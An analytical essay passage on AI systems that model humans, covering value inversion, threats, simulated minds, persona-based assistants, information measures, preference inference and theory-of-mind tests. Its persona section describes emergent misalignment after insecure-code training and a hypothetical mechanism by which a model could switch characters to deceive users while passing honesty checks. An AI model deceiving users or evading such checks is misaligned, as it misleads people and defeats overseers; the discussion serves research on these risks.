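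The risk also depends on whether the preferences are part of the system's objective. A medical AI might know that patients dislike pain but be rewarded only for correct diagnoses. Flipping the reward's sign would make its diagnoses wrong, but wouldn't give it any reason to seek out pain.

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is about the very worst outcomes, so they could accept the objection that an AI doesn't need to know our preferences to be catastrophic. An AI that pursued puzzle-solving without limit, for example, might take over every power station on Earth to run more computers. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them, while one with inverted values might keep them alive and make them suffer. How much weight the risk of inverted values deserves depends on how likely a bug that causes it is to remain until a system is powerful. A completely flipped sign is easy to spot if anyone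 reads the output, but a subtler mistake, such as inverting only the preference against pain, could be much harder to notice.

### Threats

An AI can also become dangerous because it has learned our values correctly. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that if an AI accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, other actors may gain by threatening those values. For example, suppose an AI manages a country's electricity and cares about its people. A rival AI could demand control of half the grid and threaten to release a virus if the first AI refuses. The threat works only if the rival knows, or can guess, what the first AI cares about.

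As with the flipped sign, the relevant human model is an encoding of preferences that affects what the system does. The threatened AI needs no theory of mind or knowledge of its overseer. The rival may even do most of the psychological modelling, by predicting whether the threatened AI will give in.

An AI with no interest in human values can still be threatened. The rival could threaten to delete a theorem-prover's proofs, for example. If the theorem-prover refuses to give in, it loses some proofs, whereas in the electricity case people die. But letting an AI that doesn't care about a country's people run its electricity creates other risks. It may be better to make the AI refuse to give in to threats, and make sure other actors know this, than to remove the values that make the threats possible.

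### Simulated people and unexpected agents

The remaining two arguments depend more on the idea that a system modelling human preferences may end up simulating something human-like. The worry about mind crime is that an AI's model of a person could share whatever makes people matter morally, such as the capacity to feel pain. To predict how people would react to a famine, an AI might run thousands of detailed simulations of starving people, then delete them.

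The risk of simulated people arises only with the highest grade of human model, a simulation that shares the relevant properties of a person. The simulated person doesn't have to be real, and it doesn't matter whether they are the overseer. Encoding someone's preferences or recording that they are in pain isn't enough.

One can object that predicting people usually doesn't require simulating them in enough detail for the simulation to suffer. A relief agency can estimate how many people will leave a region during a famine without simulating what each of them feels. But nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be before it could suffer, so it is hard to say where the danger starts. Avoiding human models wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because an AI that knew nothing about people might still simulate suffering animals or be able to suffer itself.

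The worry about unexpected agents is that a system that predicts people who pursue goals might contain parts that pursue goals, and these might not be the goals its designers had in mind. For example, a good way to predict a brilliant chess player's moves is to search for the strongest move, so a system that predicts them may come to contain a part that looks for ways to win. The worry applies whenever part of the system acts like an agent, even if that part can't suffer and has nothing else in common with a human.

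Kumar and Garrabrant expected human modelling to add only a little to this risk. Other kinds of training can also produce goal-seeking parts. In his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky argued that even for Go, some ways of training an AI to play arbitrarily well would create something inside it that could kill us.

### Assistants as characters

These two arguments looked fairly speculative in 2019. They are easier to connect to real systems now, because developers build AI assistants from language models that imitate human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a view that has become influential at Anthropic, where they work. They think a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. To continue a story in which a man secretly competes with a friend for a job, it helps to model what each of them wants and knows.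 Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

One piece of evidence is that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Researchers have also found that language models represent the Assistant's traits with much the same internal activity as the traits of characters in their training text. Adding activity associated with sarcasm or secrecy makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

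The account can also explain a surprising failure that resembles the flipped sign. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it, the models' output started to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training was evidence about the Assistant's character, and that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. A narrow mistake in training could have broad effects here because the model had already learned what villains are like.

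If they are right, an AI assistant's own behaviour comes from a model of a human-like character. Asking only whether the assistant models its users or its overseer would miss this. The character has beliefs and wants that affect what it does, so the model is at least an explicit model of a mind, though not of any real person's mind.

Whether this amounts to mind crime is a separate question. Marks and colleagues find it plausible but highly uncertain that AIs are conscious or matter morally. They note that assistants often express distress, but that a novelist can write a distressed character without creating anyone who suffers. They still recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it mattered morally, partly because a language model might otherwise portray it as resenting its treatment and taking revenge.

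Their account also helps explain how unexpected agents might arise. On one view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is an alien creature that only pretends to be the Assistant and could stop pretending. Between these two views, training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to be losing interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to.

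Marks and colleagues describe how such a mechanism could also deceive people. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, so someone who checked the characters for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, even though the user had received a misleading answer.

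One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It continued with "heads", the result that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held on average across 50 versions of the message, but not in the language model before it was trained as an assistant. This could mean that the language model has acquired goals of its own, or just that some of the Assistant's traits have carried over to other characters. The researchers don't think their evidence settles which is right.

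The persona account is also an argument against Garrabrant's approach to oversight. If an assistant's deception resembles human deception inside the network, researchers can learn what to look for from the many examples of lying in human writing. Garrabrant admitted in 2021 that an AI forced to discover how to reason without learning it from humans might work in an alien way that is harder to understand. Such an AI might be less able to manipulate its overseers, but if it tried to deceive them, they would have little idea what deception looked like inside it.

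## Measuring how much a system knows about humans

Several arguments against human models get stronger the more a system knows about people, so it would be useful to measure how much a system knows. Mutual information, which Garrabrant mentioned in his 2021 conversation with Shah, seems a natural candidate because it gives an answer in bits. However, the raw figure can be high for a system that has learned nothing about people, as with the calculator and the bookkeeper.

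Suppose an engineer and an AI each choose a material for the same thousand footbridges. Half have long spans and need steel, and wood is best for the rest. The AI learned about materials from laboratory measurements and has never seen anything an engineer designed. If both always choose correctly, their choices always match, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit per bridge, the maximum for a choice between two materials.

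### Subtracting the physics

In the discussion after the 2021 conversation, audience member Donald Hobson objected that mutual information was too low a bar. He thought the right measure would be closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. Garrabrant said he had meant only that a workable test for whether a system models humans would rest on a similar intuition, not that mutual information should be the test.

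Conditional mutual information has this definition:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) · p(y | z)) )

Here Z stands for the background facts, and p(x, y | z) is the probability of x and y for someone who already knows z. In the footbridge example, let Z be the length of the span. Anyone who knows the span is long also knows that the engineer and the AI will both choose steel. All three probabilities in the brackets are then 1, the logarithm is 0, and the conditional mutual information is 0 bits.

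Conditioning can also raise the figure. Suppose an AI has learned to design high railings wherever people are tall or the site is windy. Half of all places have tall people and half are windy, independently. A high railing could be due to either cause, so the railing's height alone gives only about 0.31 bits about whether the local people are tall. Someone who also knows whether the site is windy gets 0.5 bits on average, because on a calm site the railing's height shows whether the people are tall. So an observer who knows more physics may be able to learn more about people from the same object.

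The result depends heavily on which background facts go into Z. Gravity belongs there, and the average height of an adult could too, since it is also a fact about the universe. An auditor who includes height will find less information about people in a railing than one who doesn't, and neither is wrong. A figure in bits therefore means little without a list of the background facts. For the audit argument, the list should include whether each design is really good, because the danger comes from what the AI knows about the auditors' mistakes.

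Garrabrant suspected that the right concept, which he called "logical mutual information", doesn't exist yet, and said that nobody knew what it meant. He didn't elaborate, but chess suggests what it might have to handle. Probability theory normally treats everything that follows from known facts as known. The rules of chess determine which openings are best, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would also know the best openings. That reasoner would learn nothing from any agreement between AlphaZero and human players that came only from good chess. Real examiners haven't solved chess, so if they know the rules and then see AlphaZero's favourite openings, they will get better at guessing which openings people play, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. A good measure would have to attribute this improvement to chess and not to people.

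### There is only one humanity

Even with a perfect list of background facts, the formula for mutual information needs something that varies. The difficulty a commenter raised under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* matters most here, because there is only one humanity to train on. If Y is "what humans are like" and has only one possible value, then p(y) is 1, p(x, y) equals p(x), and every logarithm in the formula is 0, so the mutual information would be 0 bits even for an AI that had read every diary ever written.

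One solution is to treat Y as uncertain because the *examiner* doesn't know what humans are like. But the result then depends on how much the examiner already knows. Suppose it answers 95% of questions about human tastes correctly when it can look inside the AI, and 93% when it can't. The AI has then contributed at most a small improvement. Reporting only the improvement doesn't remove this dependence, because an examiner that already knew all the answers would never improve, whatever the AI contained.

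Another comment under the post suggests a design in which the AI forgets the dangerous facts however often someone tells it, and links to *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*. That post treats a policy as a function from possible worlds to probabilities of actions, and looks for the best policy within an allowed set. The set could be limited to policies that act the same way whatever the secret is. This makes sense for a password, because it is easy to describe worlds with different passwords. To apply it to humans, someone would have to describe worlds with different humans and decide what else would change. For example, most doors would be different if people were three metres tall.

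People vary, so researchers could measure how much a chess model's predictions improve when it is given the player's name. But that method can only detect differences between people. If every chess player tends to overlook backward moves, the name won't help the model predict those oversights.

### Two invented populations

Researchers can create the missing variation by simulating people. For example, two simulated populations could be identical except that everyone in one is left-handed and everyone in the other is right-handed. A program designs thousands of scissors, ladles and tin openers for each population. The researchers toss a coin to choose a population, then train a network to predict how much force each of that population's tools can take before it breaks. They train many copies of the network this way, with a new coin toss and a new sample of tools for each. An examiner practises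 on some of the copies, with the answers provided, and then tries to identify which population's tools each of the other copies was trained on.

The coin toss contains 1 bit. If the examiner is right with probability a, whichever way the coin landed, its guesses recover

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits. This is the same calculation as for the friend who reported a coin toss and was sometimes wrong.

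| Examiner's accuracy | Bits recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The examiner bases its guess on the copy, so the copies must contain at least as much information about the toolmakers' population as the guesses do. An accuracy of 90% shows that they contain at least 0.53 bits. If the examiner is right only half the time, it has found nothing, but another examiner might. A reliable figure also requires many copies. If the examiner is right about 18 copies out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%, or from 0.1 to 0.9 bits.

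Privacy researchers already use experiments much like this one. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines a game in which a trainer picks one of two data distributions at random and trains a model on a sample from it. An adversary then inspects the model and guesses which distribution the trainer picked. Suri and Evans had in mind threats such as a competitor inferring from a company's spam filter that the company's emails have become more negative just before it publishes its results.

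They trained 1,000 models for each distribution and tried several adversaries. The simplest tested a model on data from both distributions and guessed that it had been trained on the one where it did better. The one that needed the most computation trained 800 models of its own per distribution, then learned to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. Methods that needed less computation often did as well.

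Suri and Evans also convert the adversary's accuracy into the number of random records from the training distribution that someone would need to see to guess equally well. If the two distributions are 50% and 52% female, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to about 42 records. If they are 50% and 100% female, the same accuracy corresponds to only about three, since a single man rules out the all-female distribution. The record count is a useful correction to the figure in bits, which is the same in both cases.

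Most of the models leaked little by this standard. For a network that predicted people's incomes from census data, the median leak about the share of women was worth 0.2 records. The two possible shares had to differ by about 50 percentage points before the adversary averaged 75% accuracy in choosing between them. A network that judged patients' ages from hand X-rays leaked much more, with a median of 6.2 records. When the adversary had to estimate the share of women instead of choosing between two values, it did as well as someone with a sample of about 269 patients. Nobody had labelled this network's X-rays as male or female. A system can therefore pick up facts about a population that it wasn't trained to predict, though the amount varies widely.

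The experiment also needs careful controls. Suri and Evans reproduced the accuracies that earlier researchers had reported for the compute-intensive method, but accuracy fell considerably under stricter conditions, such as giving the trainer and the adversary separate data and making all the training sets the same size. Without such controls, the adversary may recognise something other than the property being tested. In the toolmaker experiment, if the left-handed population's tools happened to contain more steel, an examiner could score 90% by detecting the steel rather than handedness.

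Similar methods work on language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained models further on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to recover facts such as the share of patients who were female or had digestive disorders. In one method, they gave the model a neutral opening, such as a greeting to a doctor, let it write many continuations, and counted how many described a woman. This worked well when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. When it had learned only the doctors' replies, another method worked better for facts that came up mainly in the patients' questions. They trained other models on known mixtures of patients and compared how often certain words appeared. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes alignment as a defence against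 these attacks. That would help patients' privacy, but a defence that hid the information without removing it would make an auditor's job harder.

A high score in the toolmaker experiment would show that this kind of training passes on this kind of fact, but it wouldn't measure how much a system trained on real tools knows about real people. Both invented populations have hands, get tired and dislike cutting themselves. A copy could learn all of this without helping the examiner, who looks only for differences between the populations. Adding populations helps a little. With 1,024, one for each combination of ten yes/no traits, the examiner has 10 bits to find instead of 1, but someone still has to think of the traits.

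The simulated toolmakers may also leave fewer traces in their tools than real ones do. Real people design tools with habits and fashions that no programmer would think to include, so a system trained on their tools might pick up much more. A copy could also be identified just because it is better at judging left-handed scissors, which are a regularity in what people make, so the score doesn't measure whether the copy represents anyone's beliefs.

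### Information an examiner can use

An examiner can recover only the information it has the computational ability to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. According to standard information theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else.

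Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer. One first chooses a family V of predictors that the observer could use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Then one finds the predictor in V that guesses Y best without seeing X, and the one that guesses Y best when it does see X. The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which X reduces the average surprise:

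Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest with X. V-information, the first minus the second, can't be negative because predictors in V can ignore X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

For example, suppose each copy in the toolmaker experiment has an internal number that is close to 0 if the copy saw left-handed tools. If it saw right-handed tools, the number is 5 or −5, equally often. An examiner that can only multiply the number by a constant and add another constant before turning the result into a probability gets 0 bits from it, because the numbers for right-handed tools lie equally far on either side of those for left-handed tools. An examiner that can also square the number gets the full 1 bit from the same copies.

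V-information suits neural networks because they often make the information in their input easier to use. Under ordinary mutual information, processing a photograph can't add information about whether the person in it is smiling, because the raw pixels already contain all of it. V-information can increase, as it does when someone decrypts a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text, which is easier to learn from once a network has converted it into a suitable list of numbers. An auditor usually wants to know what a system has worked out about people, but ordinary mutual information counts everything that someone could in principle work out from the system's input.

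The amount of usable information also depends on the direction of prediction, unlike ordinary mutual information, which is the same both ways. Xu and colleagues give the example of functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, which modern cryptography relies on. Similarly, it may be easy to predict a building from a description of the people who will use it, but much harder to describe the people from the building.

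V-information is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which is hard to estimate for things with as many parts as a network's internal activity. One popular method for estimating mutual information can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at a time, which is 10 bits for 1,024 examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information is probably small if V isn't too complicated and there are enough examples. For typical families, their bound on the error halves when the number of examples quadruples. Collecting that many more examples is easy when they are photographs, but in the toolmaker experiment every example is a whole trained network.

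Results from different experiments are in the same unit, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) considers the framework's key strength. The paper also uses a version of the measure for single cases. This value can be negative when a clue misleads the predictor, as a player's identity sometimes does in chess.

One can combine V-information with Hobson's idea. *Data Checklist* uses a conditional form of V-information that measures what X adds for a predictor that already has certain other attributes. Suppose researchers want to predict whether city inspectors will approve a bridge designed by an AI. The best predictor in V has an average surprise of 0.8 bits when it is given only the engineering calculations, and 0.6 bits when it is also given the AI's internal activity. The AI's activity then contains 0.2 bits of usable information about the inspectors' verdict beyond what the calculations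 provide.

But these 0.2 bits might not reflect any knowledge of the inspectors. If the AI has worked out that a beam will crack, and the predictor is too weak to tell this from the calculations, the AI's activity will improve the prediction just by containing better engineering. To reduce this problem, the researchers need a family V strong enough to make full use of the background facts. That gets harder as the AI improves, because an AI that is better at engineering than every available predictor will always seem to know something extra about the inspectors.

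Usable information may be the closest we have to Garrabrant's missing concept, since it at least allows for observers who haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know. It doesn't solve the problem that there is only one humanity, because it still requires Y to vary.

### What a room reveals about its owner

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) is the best-known attempt to find out how much a capable observer could learn about people just from things they have made or arranged. Its example is a household robot that Alice has just switched on. She tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but the vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room, which is evidence that she doesn't want it broken.

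Their algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It works roughly like this:

1. Guess what Alice wants, in the form of a score for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. Work out how she would act if the guess were right. The algorithm assumes that she nearly always picks the best action when it matters a lot and acts almost at random when it doesn't.
3. Consider every sequence of events that could have led to the room as it is now, and give more weight to those that are more likely under the guess.
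4. Adjust the scores so that the present state of the room becomes more probable.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

The quantity it tries to maximise is

p(room | wants) = sum over all possible pasts of p(that past, ending in this room | wants)

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 1% of them if she did. If the vase is intact after one trip, the odds that she cares about it roughly double (0.99/0.5). If it is still intact after ten trips, the odds have gone up by a factor of more than 900.

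Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated grid rooms. They added the inferred scores to a robot's instructions and compared it with three other robots. The first only followed its instructions, the second also avoided changing any feature of the room, and the third avoided actions that would make other states of the room harder to reach.

| Room | Instructions only | Avoids changes | Keeps states reachable | Infers preferences |
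| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vase is in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train that can break runs around the room | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Alice has put apples in a basket, and the robot has no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a new battery, but the instructions don't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
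| A vase is in the robot's way but was never in Alice's | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided changes broke the toy train immediately, because that was the only way to keep the train in the same place. The robot that inferred preferences inferred from the two apples in the basket that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. It also made some mistakes about her. In the battery room, it inferred from the missing battery and the running train both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the evidence.

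The robot broke the vase in the last room because Alice would never have walked near it, whether or not she cared about it. When the researchers made the robot unsure of where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and avoided breaking it. The algorithm also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been there. If the estimate is too long, the algorithm still infers correctly what she doesn't want, but it underestimates how much she likes apples, since someone who really liked them would have picked more than two in that time.

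The robot needed a lot of help from Shah and colleagues, who gave it the relevant features and the exact physics of its room. Without the physics, it would be hard to tell what Alice had done from what would have happened anyway. As with the railing on a windy site, a system that knows more physics can learn more about people from the same evidence. This counts against the hope that an AI could be brilliant at engineering and remain ignorant of people, if it works among things people have made.

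However, the researchers also gave the robot a model of Alice's mind. The model has variables for what she wants, and it assumes that she plans sensibly and knows how the room works. The experiment shows what one can infer about a person's wants with such a model, but not that a network trained to design bridges would develop one. It also doesn't show that a room reveals how people reason, the kind of leakage Christiano worried about, because the algorithm assumes from the start how Alice reasons.

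Some preferences also leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the air to contain oxygen, but people did nothing to put it there. Their algorithm would therefore infer nothing about whether people want oxygen.

### From one room to harder cases

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) includes the idea, along with rewards, punishments and other kinds of feedback, in a general account of how people reveal their preferences. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably avoided walking on it, so the robot should too.

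The original algorithm considers every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead uses neural networks to simulate events backwards. Starting from the observed state, the algorithm infers what probably happened before it, step by step. It then simulates forwards from that past, using its current guess about what the person wants. Finally, it raises the scores of features that appear more in the backward simulation and lowers the scores of those that appear more in the forward one. If the guess is that Alice enjoys breaking vases, the forward simulation will contain a broken vase and the backward one won't, so the algorithm lowers the score for broken vases.

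They tried this on simulated bodies with realistic physics. From a single snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, the algorithm learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. It needed 50 snapshots to copy a jumping cheetah closely. With one snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, it reached 43% of the score of an AI trained on the real goal. A much simpler method, which just tried to keep the body looking like the snapshot, reached 93% on the same task, but it failed completely at keeping a pole upright and came nowhere near copying the balancing or the jumping.

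Other AI systems controlled the cheetahs, so nothing the algorithm recovered was about humans. The algorithm tries to infer the goals of whatever shaped the evidence, so it might also infer what beavers want from a beaver dam.

Later work gives the observer more evidence. *Visual Preference Inference* (2024) infers preferences, such as grouping objects by colour or shape, from a sequence of images of objects being moved around a table. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model sees several examples of a user's past behaviour and chooses the relevant preference from a list. Both approaches are more practical than using a single snapshot, but a list of possible preferences already contains much information about people.

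Lindner and colleagues mention two difficulties that more computing power may not remove. The algorithm assumes that one person arranged everything, but real places are shaped by many people who interfere with one another. And if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, an observer can't tell how clean he would like it to be without also knowing something about his week.

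## Testing for an explicit model of minds

The number of bits a system holds about people doesn't settle whether it has a variable for what Tom believes. Researchers can look for such a variable in three steps. They start with behavioural tests, because these are easy to run and show which successes need explaining. Next, they search the system's internal activity for something that varies with Tom's belief and not just with where the keys are. The system may not use what they find, so they then change it and see whether the predictions about Tom change as well.

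### False-belief stories and their variations

Language models have probably been trained on thousands of stories about people whose things get moved while they are away, along with the right answers about where those people will look. A correct answer to a famous story is therefore weak evidence of an explicit model of minds. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3 passed standard false-belief tests but failed after changes that seem trivial to people, such as making the container transparent.

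Because his altered stories are now public too, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones based on the same ideas for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave these and several older psychological tests to four models from 2025 that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and to one of the four, Claude, with its reasoning switched off. Full marks required both the right answer and the right explanation.

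| Model | What a character believes | What one character thinks another believes | Ten altered questions | Four harder altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 25% |
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | 67% | 90% | 0% |

In one of the harder questions, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is presumably in plain view on the suitcase, so he would see it as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suspect these changes to the task are obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

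Claude might have a variable for Adu's belief and still fail this way, because the variable doesn't update properly when Adu walks through the door. The tester can't tell from a wrong answer alone where the error occurred between the story and the prediction.

Claude made a different kind of mistake with its reasoning off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. The model answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps a model find a solution it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new kind of theory of mind. Their test was small, with only two questions for each kind of change, but the difference between the two versions of Claude is consistent with their explanation.

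If a system succeeds with new and altered stories, it can't have memorised the answers, but it could just be good at predicting what readers would answer. To rule that out, the tester needs stories that readers usually get wrong, like the one in which Mia moves the keys ten times.

Testers can also check whether a system applies what it can state. Gu and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. They asked whether she knew about the mould, what she would do next, and whether it was reasonable for her to do it. Models of the time usually answered the first question correctly, but they often got her behaviour wrong and did even worse at judging it. A system that used one variable for what the shopper knows to answer all three questions should have done about equally well on each.

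In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 had the opposite problem. It could use information about a mind but was bad at getting it. A thorough behavioural test would therefore cover both how a system finds out what someone believes and how it uses that information.

### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger test case for predicting human behaviour in general, not just in stories. It introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on text versions of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. The further training taught Centaur to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text.

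The researchers then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. They measured the average surprise per choice, using natural logarithms instead of bits. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice about a 64% chance, and 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did well when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and when an experiment had three slot machines instead of two.

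One of the tests was more relevant to modelling minds. Participants in an earlier study guessed the moves of either other people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy but the artificial ones with only 35%, and the human participants had shown a similar pattern. So Centaur had learned something specific to people, which could be a model of what players want or just a pattern in how people play.

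Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, described Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about whether copied behaviour is a sign that the model and the human mind share mechanisms. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. This may not be evidence of a shared mechanism, because people tend to be slow when a choice is hard, which is also when they disagree with one another. Any model that accurately estimates how divided people are should predict slow responses fairly well, however it gets its estimates.

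Other critics removed parts of the text to find out what Centaur was using. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur mostly ignored the order and again beat the psychologists' models on all four.
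- They deleted everything except the participant's past choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether someone tends to repeat a choice or switch. However, Centaur did significantly worse after every change than with the full text, so it was using some of what they had removed. Ignoring the order to answer J also isn't clearly a fault, because the developers had trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the participants hadn't received that order.

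Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader version of the experiment, although with smaller models of the same type and not with Centaur itself. They tested eight models on 27 experiments and measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

R = (ln k − surprise after the change) / (ln k − surprise with the full text)

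Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the surprise from guessing at random. With two options, ln k is about 0.69. If a model's surprise rises from 0.44 to 0.57, R is about 0.5, so the model has kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

| What the model can read | R |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout of each round and the past choices, with phrases like "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
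| Little more than the past choices | −0.26 |

The models depended mainly on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. On average, past choices alone made predictions worse. Earlier critics had looked at only a few tasks, and Oh and Gobet note that in some of those, past choices predict the next one well.

The models had never seen text with the details blanked out, so the negative numbers may partly reflect the unfamiliar format. Training a new model on the blanked-out text would be a fairer test of how much past choices reveal. Success after information is removed is easier to interpret than failure, because the model can't be using what was removed.

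Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This made almost no difference in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but it mattered in one where each offer of money depended on the previous answer. The models therefore seem to use each task's structure sensibly. Even so, Oh and Gobet don't consider them theories of cognition, because the models don't specify any mechanism that produces a choice.

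The clearest evidence that accurate predictions don't establish the mechanism comes from *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026), by two of Centaur's creators. The paper introduces CORE, a model with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur. CORE reads the record of an experiment and stores associations in layers of memory. It keeps only what its memory hadn't already predicted, and old associations fade. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may not be entirely even, because CORE had learned from other participants in these same studies, some of which may have been new to Centaur.

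When Binz and Schulz ran the experiments with CORE as the participant, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did best on exploration (11 of 11) and worst on language and social judgement (7 of 12). They think it did worse there because it was trained only on psychology experiments.

Nothing in CORE's design distinguishes what a participant believes from what is true, and most of these experiments don't require it to. The record contains what the participant saw, so a system can usually predict their choices by working out what that evidence suggests. An experiment that deceived participants would better test whether a system represents their beliefs. Suppose the system's input states that the left slot machine pays best, but that the experimenter told the participant it was broken. A system that represented only the machines would predict that she plays the left one, while one that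 represented her belief would predict that she avoids it.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

There is also a theoretical argument that behaviour can reveal a model inside a system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely a given action in a given situation is to lead to a particular next situation.

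In one of their examples, a robot can either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and tell her about it. Suppose she comes with probability 0.7 each time the robot calls her. A tester can find this number by giving the robot a choice between two goals, both of which require it to call her 100 times. If the robot turns left first, she must come no more than k times. If it turns right first, she must come more than k times. A competent robot will turn right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. Trying different values of k shows that it switches at around 70, so its choices reveal the probability even if the robot can't state it.

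The theorem limits the error of this estimate:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would. If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 100, the estimate is within about 0.07 of P. If n is 1,000, it is within about 0.02. Even if δ is 0.9, the error is at most about 0.06 when n is 1,000, so an agent that often fails must still carry fairly accurate information about P if it can handle goals with many steps.

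This result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state, always make the same choice in the same circumstances, and be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without its choices giving us even a rough estimate of the probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system that only picks a single output for an immediate result.

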